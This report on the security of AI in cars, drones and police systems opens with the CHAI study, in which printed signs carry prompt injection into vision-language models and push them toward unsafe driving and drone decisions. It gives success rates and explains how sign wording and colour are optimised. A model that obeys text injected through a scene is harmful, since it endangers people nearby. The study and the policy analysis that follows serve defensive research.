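Some newer vehicles and drones use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and can explain a driving decision in words. An attacker can mislead such a model with a sign it can read, which is a form of prompt injection. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing both the wording and the appearance of the sign. The program tries many combinations on photographs of a scene and keeps those that most often produce the answer the attacker wants.

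They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model gave the attacker's answer. In the first three tasks, the signs appeared in pictures that the program had not used to design them.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone picks a rooftop for an emergency landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
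| Drone searches for a police car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car decides what to do in traffic | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The researchers used a real robot car and printed the signs on paper. Another robot blocked the car's way, so the right decision was to stop. In one case GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but took the sign to mean that going ahead was safe. InternVL2.5 followed the signs less often, perhaps because it was worse at reading them. Even with no sign present, it made dangerous choices more often than GPT-4o, including a third of the time in the traffic task.

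The wording mattered more than the appearance, but a well-chosen color could still make a failed attack succeed. Signs in Chinese, Spanish or a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand what a sign was for.

In the test closest to police work, an officer asks a drone to find a missing patrol car. The attacker puts a police label on top of a civilian car, and the drone follows that car. Someone fleeing the police could do something similar to a stranger's car so that officers stop the wrong driver. No one has reported such an attack on a police drone.

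Burbano and colleagues' experiments favored the attacker by assuming that he could query the model in advance and knew its operator's instructions. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may resist better. But later research has found weaknesses in other driving models. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that corrupted text inputs could lead to collisions and wrong-lane driving in simulation, though one model, Alpamayo 1.5, was more robust. Some of the simulated cars drove badly even without an attack, and an attack could replace one kind of failure with another.

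### What attackers have done to cars

No malicious attacker is publicly known to have injured anyone by remotely taking over the brakes or steering of a moving car. NHTSA listed no complaints, crashes or injuries when it opened its file on the Jeep in July 2015, and FCA US had seen no use of the flaw outside research.

The known attacks on cars have mostly been simpler. In 2010 police in Austin, Texas, arrested a former employee of a car dealer for allegedly using a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealer had fitted the cars with devices that could stop them from starting if the buyers missed payments. In September 2022 someone used false orders to send dozens of Moscow taxis to the same address, causing a traffic jam. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which confused the sensors.

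Spying through cars has done more personal harm. The New York Times reported in 2023 that abusive partners had used car apps to track women. Some police officers have used license plate readers in a similar way.

### Flaws that expose whole fleets

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 flaws in car software reported from 2022 to 2024. They found that the weak points had shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*. McRae (2026) reports in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* that more than a third of the flaws came from outside apps, websites and cloud services. A flaw in a cloud service can affect every car that uses the service.

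In November 2024, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website for Subaru employees. With only a license plate number, they could have unlocked or started almost any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada or Japan. They could also have seen where the car had been over the past year, to within five meters. Curry tried this on his mother's car and found about 1,600 recorded locations. The two also unlocked a friend's car with her permission, and she received no notification. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that the company fixed the flaw within 24 hours and that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

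Curry thought the larger problem was that ordinary employees had such broad access. An 18-year-old employee in Texas could look up a Californian's billing details without raising an alarm, because these searches were part of the job. Police departments that share plate reader records have the same problem.

In 2026 the pair found a similar way into two other carmakers' systems. *Hacking Two Automakers* (Shah and Curry, 2026) reports that they could have used any connected customer account to locate a car, work its locks, and start or stop its engine. A default administrator password on the login servers contributed to the flaw, according to *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026). In Australia, Shah also found administrator credentials in code that a public website sent to every visitor (*unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, 2026).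 Both carmakers fixed the flaw within about two hours of the report. The researchers tested the whole attack only on American accounts and agreed not to name the companies, so customers can't tell whether their cars were exposed.

These flaws gave access to the functions of an owner's app, which do not include the brakes or steering. A stalker could still have found and opened a victim's car.

Repair is harder when the flaw is in the car. In July 2026 computer scientists described an anti-theft device that dealers, mostly in Southern California, had installed in at least 2.2 million cars. The devices all shared one key, as the Unitree robots did. A thief within about five yards could unlock the doors or keep the car from starting, but could not stop a car that was already running. The device stays active even if the buyer declined to pay for it. The maker released a fix on July 20, but owners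 have to install it through an app, and many don't know they have the device, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. The researchers informed NHTSA, but the university's announcement mentions no recall.

### Recalls, security rules and outside testers

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars must tell NHTSA and the owners, and repair the cars free of charge. If the company refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. The law also covers equipment such as radios.

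NHTSA is less willing to act when the danger depends on a crime. In 2023, the attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia asked it to order a recall of Kia and Hyundai cars that thieves could start with simple tools because they lacked an electronic immobilizer. The agency had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. It declined, partly because federal rules did not require an immobilizer and the thefts resulted from criminal conduct. A carmaker could also argue that hacking is criminal conduct, although Fiat Chrysler did recall its cars in 2015.

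Recalls happen after someone has found a flaw, but UN Regulation No. 155, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in 2020, requires security work before a car goes on sale. A carmaker must have a *cyber security management system*, an organized process for finding risks, reducing them, testing the result and controlling risks from suppliers. The process must continue after the sale, when the carmaker must watch for attacks and respond to them. The system's certificate lasts at most three years, and the carmaker must report to the approval authority at least once a year. The threats it must consider include attacks on the servers behind its cars, such as the servers that Curry and Shah entered.

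The European Union applied the regulation to new car models in July 2022 and to all new cars in July 2024. A company needs approval to sell a model, and an authority can refuse or withdraw it. Porsche stopped selling its gasoline-powered Macan in the EU in 2024 because the older design did not comply. But the regulation mainly sets requirements for a company's process, and a certified company can still leave a default password on a server. The United States does not use this approval system, and NHTSA's security guidance for carmakers is voluntary.

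Carmakers have also become more willing to let outsiders report security flaws. General Motors opened a program for these reports in January 2016. Fiat Chrysler followed that July with rewards of $150 to $1,500, a year after the Jeep attack. American copyright law had made it risky to bypass the locks on a car's software, but an exemption approved in 2015 allows good-faith security research on cars. Researchers still need to be careful with servers, because these belong to someone else.

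### How police AI compares

A car's owner often rides in it and may suffer if it fails, although NHTSA noted that a hacked Jeep could also endanger people nearby. A police department is in much less danger from the mistakes of its license plate readers. When a Flock camera in Toledo misread a plate, officers held the driver at gunpoint. Patrol cars and robots are partial exceptions, because officers ride in them or work beside them.

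Car buyers can also choose another brand, but people can't choose which face recognition system the police use on them. The police even have a reason to keep some errors. British police chiefs dropped a less biased threshold because it gave forces fewer leads. Lawsuits like the one Detroit settled create some pressure to improve. Still, the difference from carmakers is smaller than it seems. Fiat Chrysler left older cars unrepaired for eighteen months even though its own customers were at risk, and acted only when a public demonstration was imminent.

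No American agency can recall police AI the way NHTSA can recall cars. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a vendor, but it has no routine system for finding and repairing dangerous police software. The EU's AI Act gives authorities broader powers over some AI systems. California came closest to a recall when it blocked access to the Los Angeles police's records in CalGang, which it could do because the state ran the database.

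Many police systems would be easier to repair than a car. A vendor that runs its software on its own servers can update it for every department at once, just as the carrier protected every Jeep by closing one port. Flock could have required multi-factor authentication for all its customers this way. Regulators therefore need the power to require a fix more than a way to deliver it.

Outsiders can test some police equipment almost as easily as cars. Curry tested his mother's Subaru, and researchers have taken apart plate readers and Unitree robot dogs. But outsiders can't buy access to a police face database or a county's risk score. The National Physical Laboratory could measure bias in Britain's face search only because it had access to the software and to police photographs. The copyright exemption for security research now extends beyond cars, but it doesn't help a researcher who has no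 lawful access to the system.

### Harm that nobody notices

The most serious flaw in the comparison is that a person whom software wrongly matches to a suspect may never find out. A driver whose brakes fail knows immediately, even if investigators need weeks to determine whether a hacker was responsible. Robert Williams learned of his false match because detectives showed him the suspect's picture after arresting him. If they had only watched his house for a week, he would not have known to complain.

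NHTSA relies partly on complaints from drivers to find defects. A similar agency for police AI would receive few complaints from people who had been wrongly flagged, so a low number would not mean that the system was safe. The agency would have to look for errors itself, for example by searching for known faces or comparing a sample of alerts with the original photographs.

However, regulators need not wait for a victim when harm is hard to see. NHTSA had no crashes on file when it opened its Jeep inquiry, which it based on a demonstration and the researchers' report. A regulator could likewise open an inquiry into an exposed police camera or a face search with a high false positive rate.

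Updating a Jeep's software makes it safe to drive, but fixing face search software doesn't cancel an arrest or remove a false lead from a case file. Someone would still have to find the earlier errors and notify the people affected, as carmakers notify owners of a recall. California sends similar notification letters for CalGang. Sending such letters requires a record of whom the software affected, and some departments can't even list their AI-written reports.

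## The rules on securing police AI

In October 2021, before any major law on AI existed, the European Parliament warned in a recital of *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) that deliberately poisoning the data used by police software can "produce biased results" and do "exponentially greater levels of harm" to individuals and groups. The recital cites no example, and no case involving police has become public since.

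Paragraph 11 of the resolution covers hacking and data leaks. It calls for police to use only systems with security designed in from the start, and for a person to oversee certain critical applications before they operate. Paragraph 12 adds that no police AI should be able to harm people physically. A robot that fired a Taser autonomously would clearly violate this. The bomb disposal robot that killed a man in Dallas might not, since officers steered it and set off the charge.

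*EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (Pingen, 2021) gives the European Parliament's vote as 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution was not binding, but Parliament still had to negotiate the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed six months earlier.

### Which police systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned some police uses of AI since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Nobody may use AI to build a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from security cameras or, as Clearview AI did, from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime, and they normally need permission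 from a court or an independent authority first.

Police may still use a prediction about a person if it is also based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Those facts usually come from police records, so a false arrest report could make a banned prediction look lawful.

Other systems are legal but *high-risk*, so their makers and users have duties on security, data quality, record keeping and human oversight. These include face recognition systems that identify people at a distance. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, according to a provision reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation in May. The table draws on the Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a help page with examples for police.

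| System | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a suspect's or prisoner's risk of reoffending | Yes | It profiles a person |
| Software that checks whether a video or a phone's data has been altered | Yes | It judges how reliable evidence is |
| Software that recovers data from a device | No | It retrieves evidence without judging it |
| License plate reader | No | It identifies vehicles |
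| Map of likely crimes | No, unless it profiles individuals | It assesses places |
| Robot or drone that looks for weapons at a crime scene | No, unless it also identifies people | It assesses the surroundings |
| Gunshot detector | No | It reacts to sounds |

These examples help authorities apply the Act but don't bind the courts. Asking whether a system assesses a person is a reasonable way to find software that might discriminate, but a poor way to find software that an attacker might exploit. Researchers have documented serious flaws in plate readers, phone-copying tools and robot dogs, yet under these examples the Act's security duties usually wouldn't apply to any of the three. The Commission concedes that plate data can create privacy risks if it lets someone reconstruct a person's travels, but it treats this as a question of how police later use the data.

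### What Article 15 requires

The main security rule for high-risk systems is Article 15. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives its text, which requires these systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how they work. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning
- *model poisoning*, which means tampering with a ready-made component that a vendor builds into its own model
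- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, such as querying a model until its answers reveal whose records it learned from

A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that makers should also consider the security of the computers and networks on which the AI runs. A face search system with a well-defended model would therefore still fall short if its server used the factory password.

Article 15 sets no minimum level of resistance, requiring only that the protection suit the circumstances and the risks. A vendor whose software withstands 90 of 100 known eyeglass patterns, for example, can't tell from the text whether that is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. compared these provisions with machine learning research and found shortcomings. Their analysis is meant to inform technical standards and measurement methods that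 vendors could use to test their software.

The phrase "third parties" also leaves it unclear whether Article 15 covers police officers who corrupt the data. An officer who enters false arrests is an authorized insider and exploits no flaw in the software. The clause on poisoning doesn't restrict who the attacker can be, so a regulator could still apply it to the officer. But a vendor that reads Article 15 narrowly might protect its training data against hackers and not against its customers.

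Article 15 also requires the maker of a high-risk system that keeps learning after its release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Crime maps are the best-known example of this problem in policing, but the Commission's examples place them outside the high-risk group as long as they score neighborhoods and not individuals. A vendor could therefore sell such a map without any correction for feedback, including the one Ensign and colleagues proposed.

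Most of these systems can be sold without an outside check. A company that makes a tool for predicting reoffending, for example, assesses the product itself and declares that it complies with the rules. National authorities can investigate afterward and demand the training data, which gives them more access than an American defense lawyer has when trying to examine a score.

### Incident reports and the closed register

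The maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. The police must also report incidents they discover, but they don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

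This reporting duty depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it to the software. If a vendor finds poisoned records before it releases a model, no serious incident has occurred, so the vendor doesn't have to report them, even though other vendors may have bought the same data. UN Regulation No. 155 places a broader duty on carmakers, who must report to their approval authority every year.

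The Act also creates a mostly public EU database of high-risk systems. Police systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, so someone police stop after a face match can't look up which product they used. Regulators who look it up will find only an outline, because the maker doesn't have to describe what data the system uses or how it works.

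### High-risk duties postponed to December 2027

The duties for high-risk police systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of technical standards and other support. Vendors had a fair complaint, because Article 15 is hard to follow without such standards. But for people wrongly given a high risk score, the delay means another 16 months without protections that the EU has already agreed are necessary.

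Older systems get more time to comply. Before the Omnibus, AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explained that the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. But the Act as first adopted requires systems that public authorities use to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. Police could therefore use an unchanged risk-scoring system for years before Article 15 applied to it.

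### The Law Enforcement Directive

Until then, the EU's 2016 data protection law for police, the Law Enforcement Directive, fills part of the gap. It applies whenever police process personal data, with or without AI, so it covers plate records. It requires police to keep unauthorized people away from equipment and data, control who can enter or change records, and make sure a malfunction can't corrupt them. After a breach that could put people at risk, the police have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the risk is high, they must generally also tell the people affected, but they can delay or omit this to protect an investigation.

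Article 11 of the directive restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A country can allow them only if its law gives the person safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene. Police can formally comply by having an officer approve every result. In 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted a similar rule in the general data protection law more strictly, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A court that applied the same reasoning to the police would ask whether the officer who approved a match or a score had really considered anything else.

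Two lesser-known duties are relevant to falsified records. Police must distinguish, as far as possible, between facts and personal assessments. On a Los Angeles interview card, the claim that a man had admitted gang membership would count as a fact, while an officer's view of his blue bandana would count as an assessment. Police must also log who consulted or changed a record, when, and why.

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, but in 2025 its Parliament removed the duty to log a reason for consulting or disclosing a record. The change has some logic, because an officer who is spying on a former partner won't record that as the reason. Some American officers typed "investigation" before such searches. But a false reason can also be evidence against the officer who entered it. In November 2026 the British government announced safeguards and a watchdog for face recognition, but they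 are not yet law.

### The FBI's security policy

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The closest it has to a nationwide security standard for police computers is the CJIS Security Policy, named after the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services division. The policy protects information from the FBI's shared databases, such as criminal histories, fingerprints and the list of stolen cars. Anyone who handles that information must follow the policy, including a small-town police department and the company that runs its servers.

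The policy requires multi-factor authentication, and since October 2024 auditors have been able to penalize departments that don't use it. At least once every three years, the FBI audits the agency responsible for each state, usually the state police, and that agency audits local departments. A department that fails badly enough can lose access to the FBI's databases, which few police forces could work without. Most regulators can't threaten a penalty this severe, but up to three years can pass between audits, which is a long time.

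The policy covers only some plate reader data. It applies to a hot list from the FBI's stolen car file and to a personal record that an officer retrieves after an alert. It probably doesn't cover photographs of ordinary cars passing a camera, since these don't come from the FBI, even though a month of them can reveal where someone worships or sees a doctor. This gap helps explain how Flock could still leave the second login step optional for older customers in November 2025, when two members of Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. The policy also puts the duty on whoever handles FBI data, and it doesn't set the default settings of a product that holds mostly other data.

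The policy is a computer security standard, and an auditor who follows it will check passwords, encryption and access rights. It doesn't require anyone to test whether a model was trained on false records.

### Guidance for federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued a memorandum on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes facial matching, crime forecasts, risk assessments of individuals, and tracking private vehicles over time in public places. The memorandum therefore treats plate tracking and crime maps as more dangerous than the European Commission does.

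An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum binds only federal agencies such as the FBI, not the thousands of local departments that make most American arrests.

### The No FLOCK Act and its rivals

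Congress has not set rules for plate readers either. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) found no specific federal framework in September, only general laws on investigations and a patchwork of state rules. Representative Greg Steube told Focal News that in his Florida district, "every law enforcement agency has different rules and policies" (*Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras*, 2026). A town's strict rules give its drivers little protection if an agency with lax rules can search the town's camera records.

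Two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act in September 2026. As Constantin describes it, the act would tie federal highway money to state limits on plate readers. Congress can't easily command local police, but it can influence states because they depend on that money. Members had already tried a similar approach with an amendment that would have barred recipients of highway funds from using the cameras at all.

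The bill has not become law. On November 10, Focal News counted at least nine pending or expected proposals on plate readers and reported that no national rules were in force. Smalley (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* that it was unclear whether leaders would make time for a vote before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced.

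Most of the rival bills would reduce the use of the cameras without making them more secure. Representative Thomas Massie's Flock-Off Act would cut off federal money for them, with some exceptions. Steube's bill would generally require federal agencies to get a warrant before using the networks. The Ban Flock Act would stop federal agencies from using plate readers and deny federal funds to state and local governments that use them (Cox, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage*). It would also let people sue the federal government. Removing a camera stops anyone from hacking it, but towns that can do without federal money could keep theirs as they are.

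Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act deals more directly with security. It would require encryption, written approval for each search, regular audits by supervisors, and deletion of records after ten days except in active investigations. The time limit would help most, because hackers can't steal deleted records. Encryption alone would do less, since hackers have already found the key on a Flock camera. A useful rule would also specify where vendors may keep the key.

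### Two voluntary plans

INTERPOL, the international police organization, and UNICRI, a United Nations crime research institute, published a toolkit in June 2023 to help police develop, buy and use AI responsibly. INTERPOL describes it as seven resources and a user guide, funded partly by the EU. One of its principles is that systems should be robust and safe, so that they work reliably and resist errors and attacks. It includes a questionnaire for assessing the risks of a particular system, which could help a police chief who doesn't know what to ask a vendor. But nobody checks the answers, and a department can ignore the toolkit without consequence.

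*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) proposed "AI Security Compliance" programs that would be compulsory for government uses of AI and for any company selling AI to the government, but optional for lower-risk private uses. Before deploying a system, its owner would have to consider how someone might attack it. The owner would also have to change its computer practices to make attacks harder and prepare a response in case one succeeds. The paper named police among five areas that needed immediate attention.

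Comiter modeled the plan on the payment card industry, where a shop that handles cards must meet a common security standard. This works partly because card companies can fine a business or stop handling its payments. A standard for police departments needs a similar penalty, and the FBI can already impose one by cutting off access to its databases. Adding questions about training data and manipulated images to the FBI's audits might be the quickest way to put Comiter's plan into practice, but the audit teams would first need people who understand machine learning.

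His plan rests on the argument that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from ordinary hacking because they exploit limits of the method and don't need a bug. This is true of eyeglass patterns and poisoned records. But in the police incidents known so far, intruders and spies have mostly used passwords, open connections and valid logins. A compliance program that concentrated on attacks specific to AI would miss these intrusions.

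### Would the rules have protected the exposed cameras?

The AI Act would probably not have applied to the Condor cameras that Flock left open to the internet in 2025, even if police in an EU city had owned them and the Act's high-risk duties had been in force. A Condor zooms in on faces, but in the published reports it did not identify anyone, and the Commission excludes video software that detects behavior without identifying people.

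The Law Enforcement Directive would have applied. Letting strangers watch and download a month of footage would plainly violate its security rules, and the police would have had to report the breach once they learned of it. But the police could have had a legal duty to keep strangers out and still not known that the connection was open. They or Flock could have found it with the same public search engine that the researchers used. Requiring owners to scan for their own devices every week would have been cheap and might well have caught the mistake.

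The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fits this case better because it applies to a camera whether or not the software inside counts as high-risk AI. From December 11, 2027, it will require makers of most connected products to sell them with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws.

American rules would have done less. The FBI's policy would not normally cover video of a playground, because the video doesn't come from an FBI database. The White House memorandum doesn't apply to city police departments. Hawley's encryption rule applies to license plate readers, and encrypting stored video does little good when a control panel shows the video to anyone who opens it.

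### Would they have revealed a poisoned score?

A reoffending score is high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 15 explicitly covers data poisoning. The score's maker must also check the training data for bias and declare the score's accuracy. But careful poisoning can make a score discriminate with little loss of accuracy, as in the earlier example of two neighborhoods.

The Act also requires makers to state, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. These figures could reveal the attack, but only if the maker tests the system on records the attacker hasn't altered. In the two-neighborhood example, the poisoned model would look slightly better than the original if both were tested on the poisoned records.

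Human review wouldn't reveal a difference in error rates between groups, because an officer or judge sees one defendant's score at a time, and a false high score looks like any other. Incident reporting wouldn't help until someone had already found the pattern. In the United States, no federal rule requires a county to compare error rates between groups before it uses a score.

### The argument over secrecy

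Police and vendors argue that openness helps criminals. A burglar who knows where the cameras are can drive around them, and a wanted man who knows the face recognition threshold can test disguises until his score falls below it. Publishing an unrepaired flaw puts every department with the same product at risk of attack. Vendors add that competitors could copy their methods. Some secrecy also protects the public. Hawley's bill would exempt drivers' data from public records requests, since a stalker could file one.

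A dispute over a map shows how hard it can be to decide what security researchers should be free to publish. In September 2026 the security researcher Joshua Michael published the locations of more than 170,000 Flock cameras, though the company says it has 120,000. Smalley reports that Michael said he had collected location data with an access token exposed on Flock's website, and that Flock sent him a letter threatening legal action and told customers he was a malicious actor. Flock did not comment. People have been tearing down its cameras, so the company has a real reason to object to a map. But residents can't judge a surveillance network if they don't know its size, and criminals could also have used an exposed token.

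Critics answer that secrecy mostly hides flaws from the people who would get them fixed. Attackers can buy the same equipment, steal it or find it by scanning the internet, while defendants usually can't get access to it. The European Parliament noted in its resolution that people under investigation have difficulty learning how a police system works, and so challenging its results in court. Senator Ron Wyden, who doubts that vendors will regulate themselves, concluded that abuse of Flock cameras is "inevitable" and that the company accepts no responsibility for preventing or detecting it.

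Much of the information critics want would be of little use to an attacker, including error rates by race, the number of break-ins and the results of a security test after the repairs. Few critics ask for passwords, unrepaired flaws or the names on a watchlist, which would help an attacker get in or expose people to harm. The face-match threshold is a closer case. Publishing it helps a wanted man only if he can also run the same software on his own face. But without it, nobody outside the police can tell which of the National Physical Laboratory's error rates applies to the searches police run.
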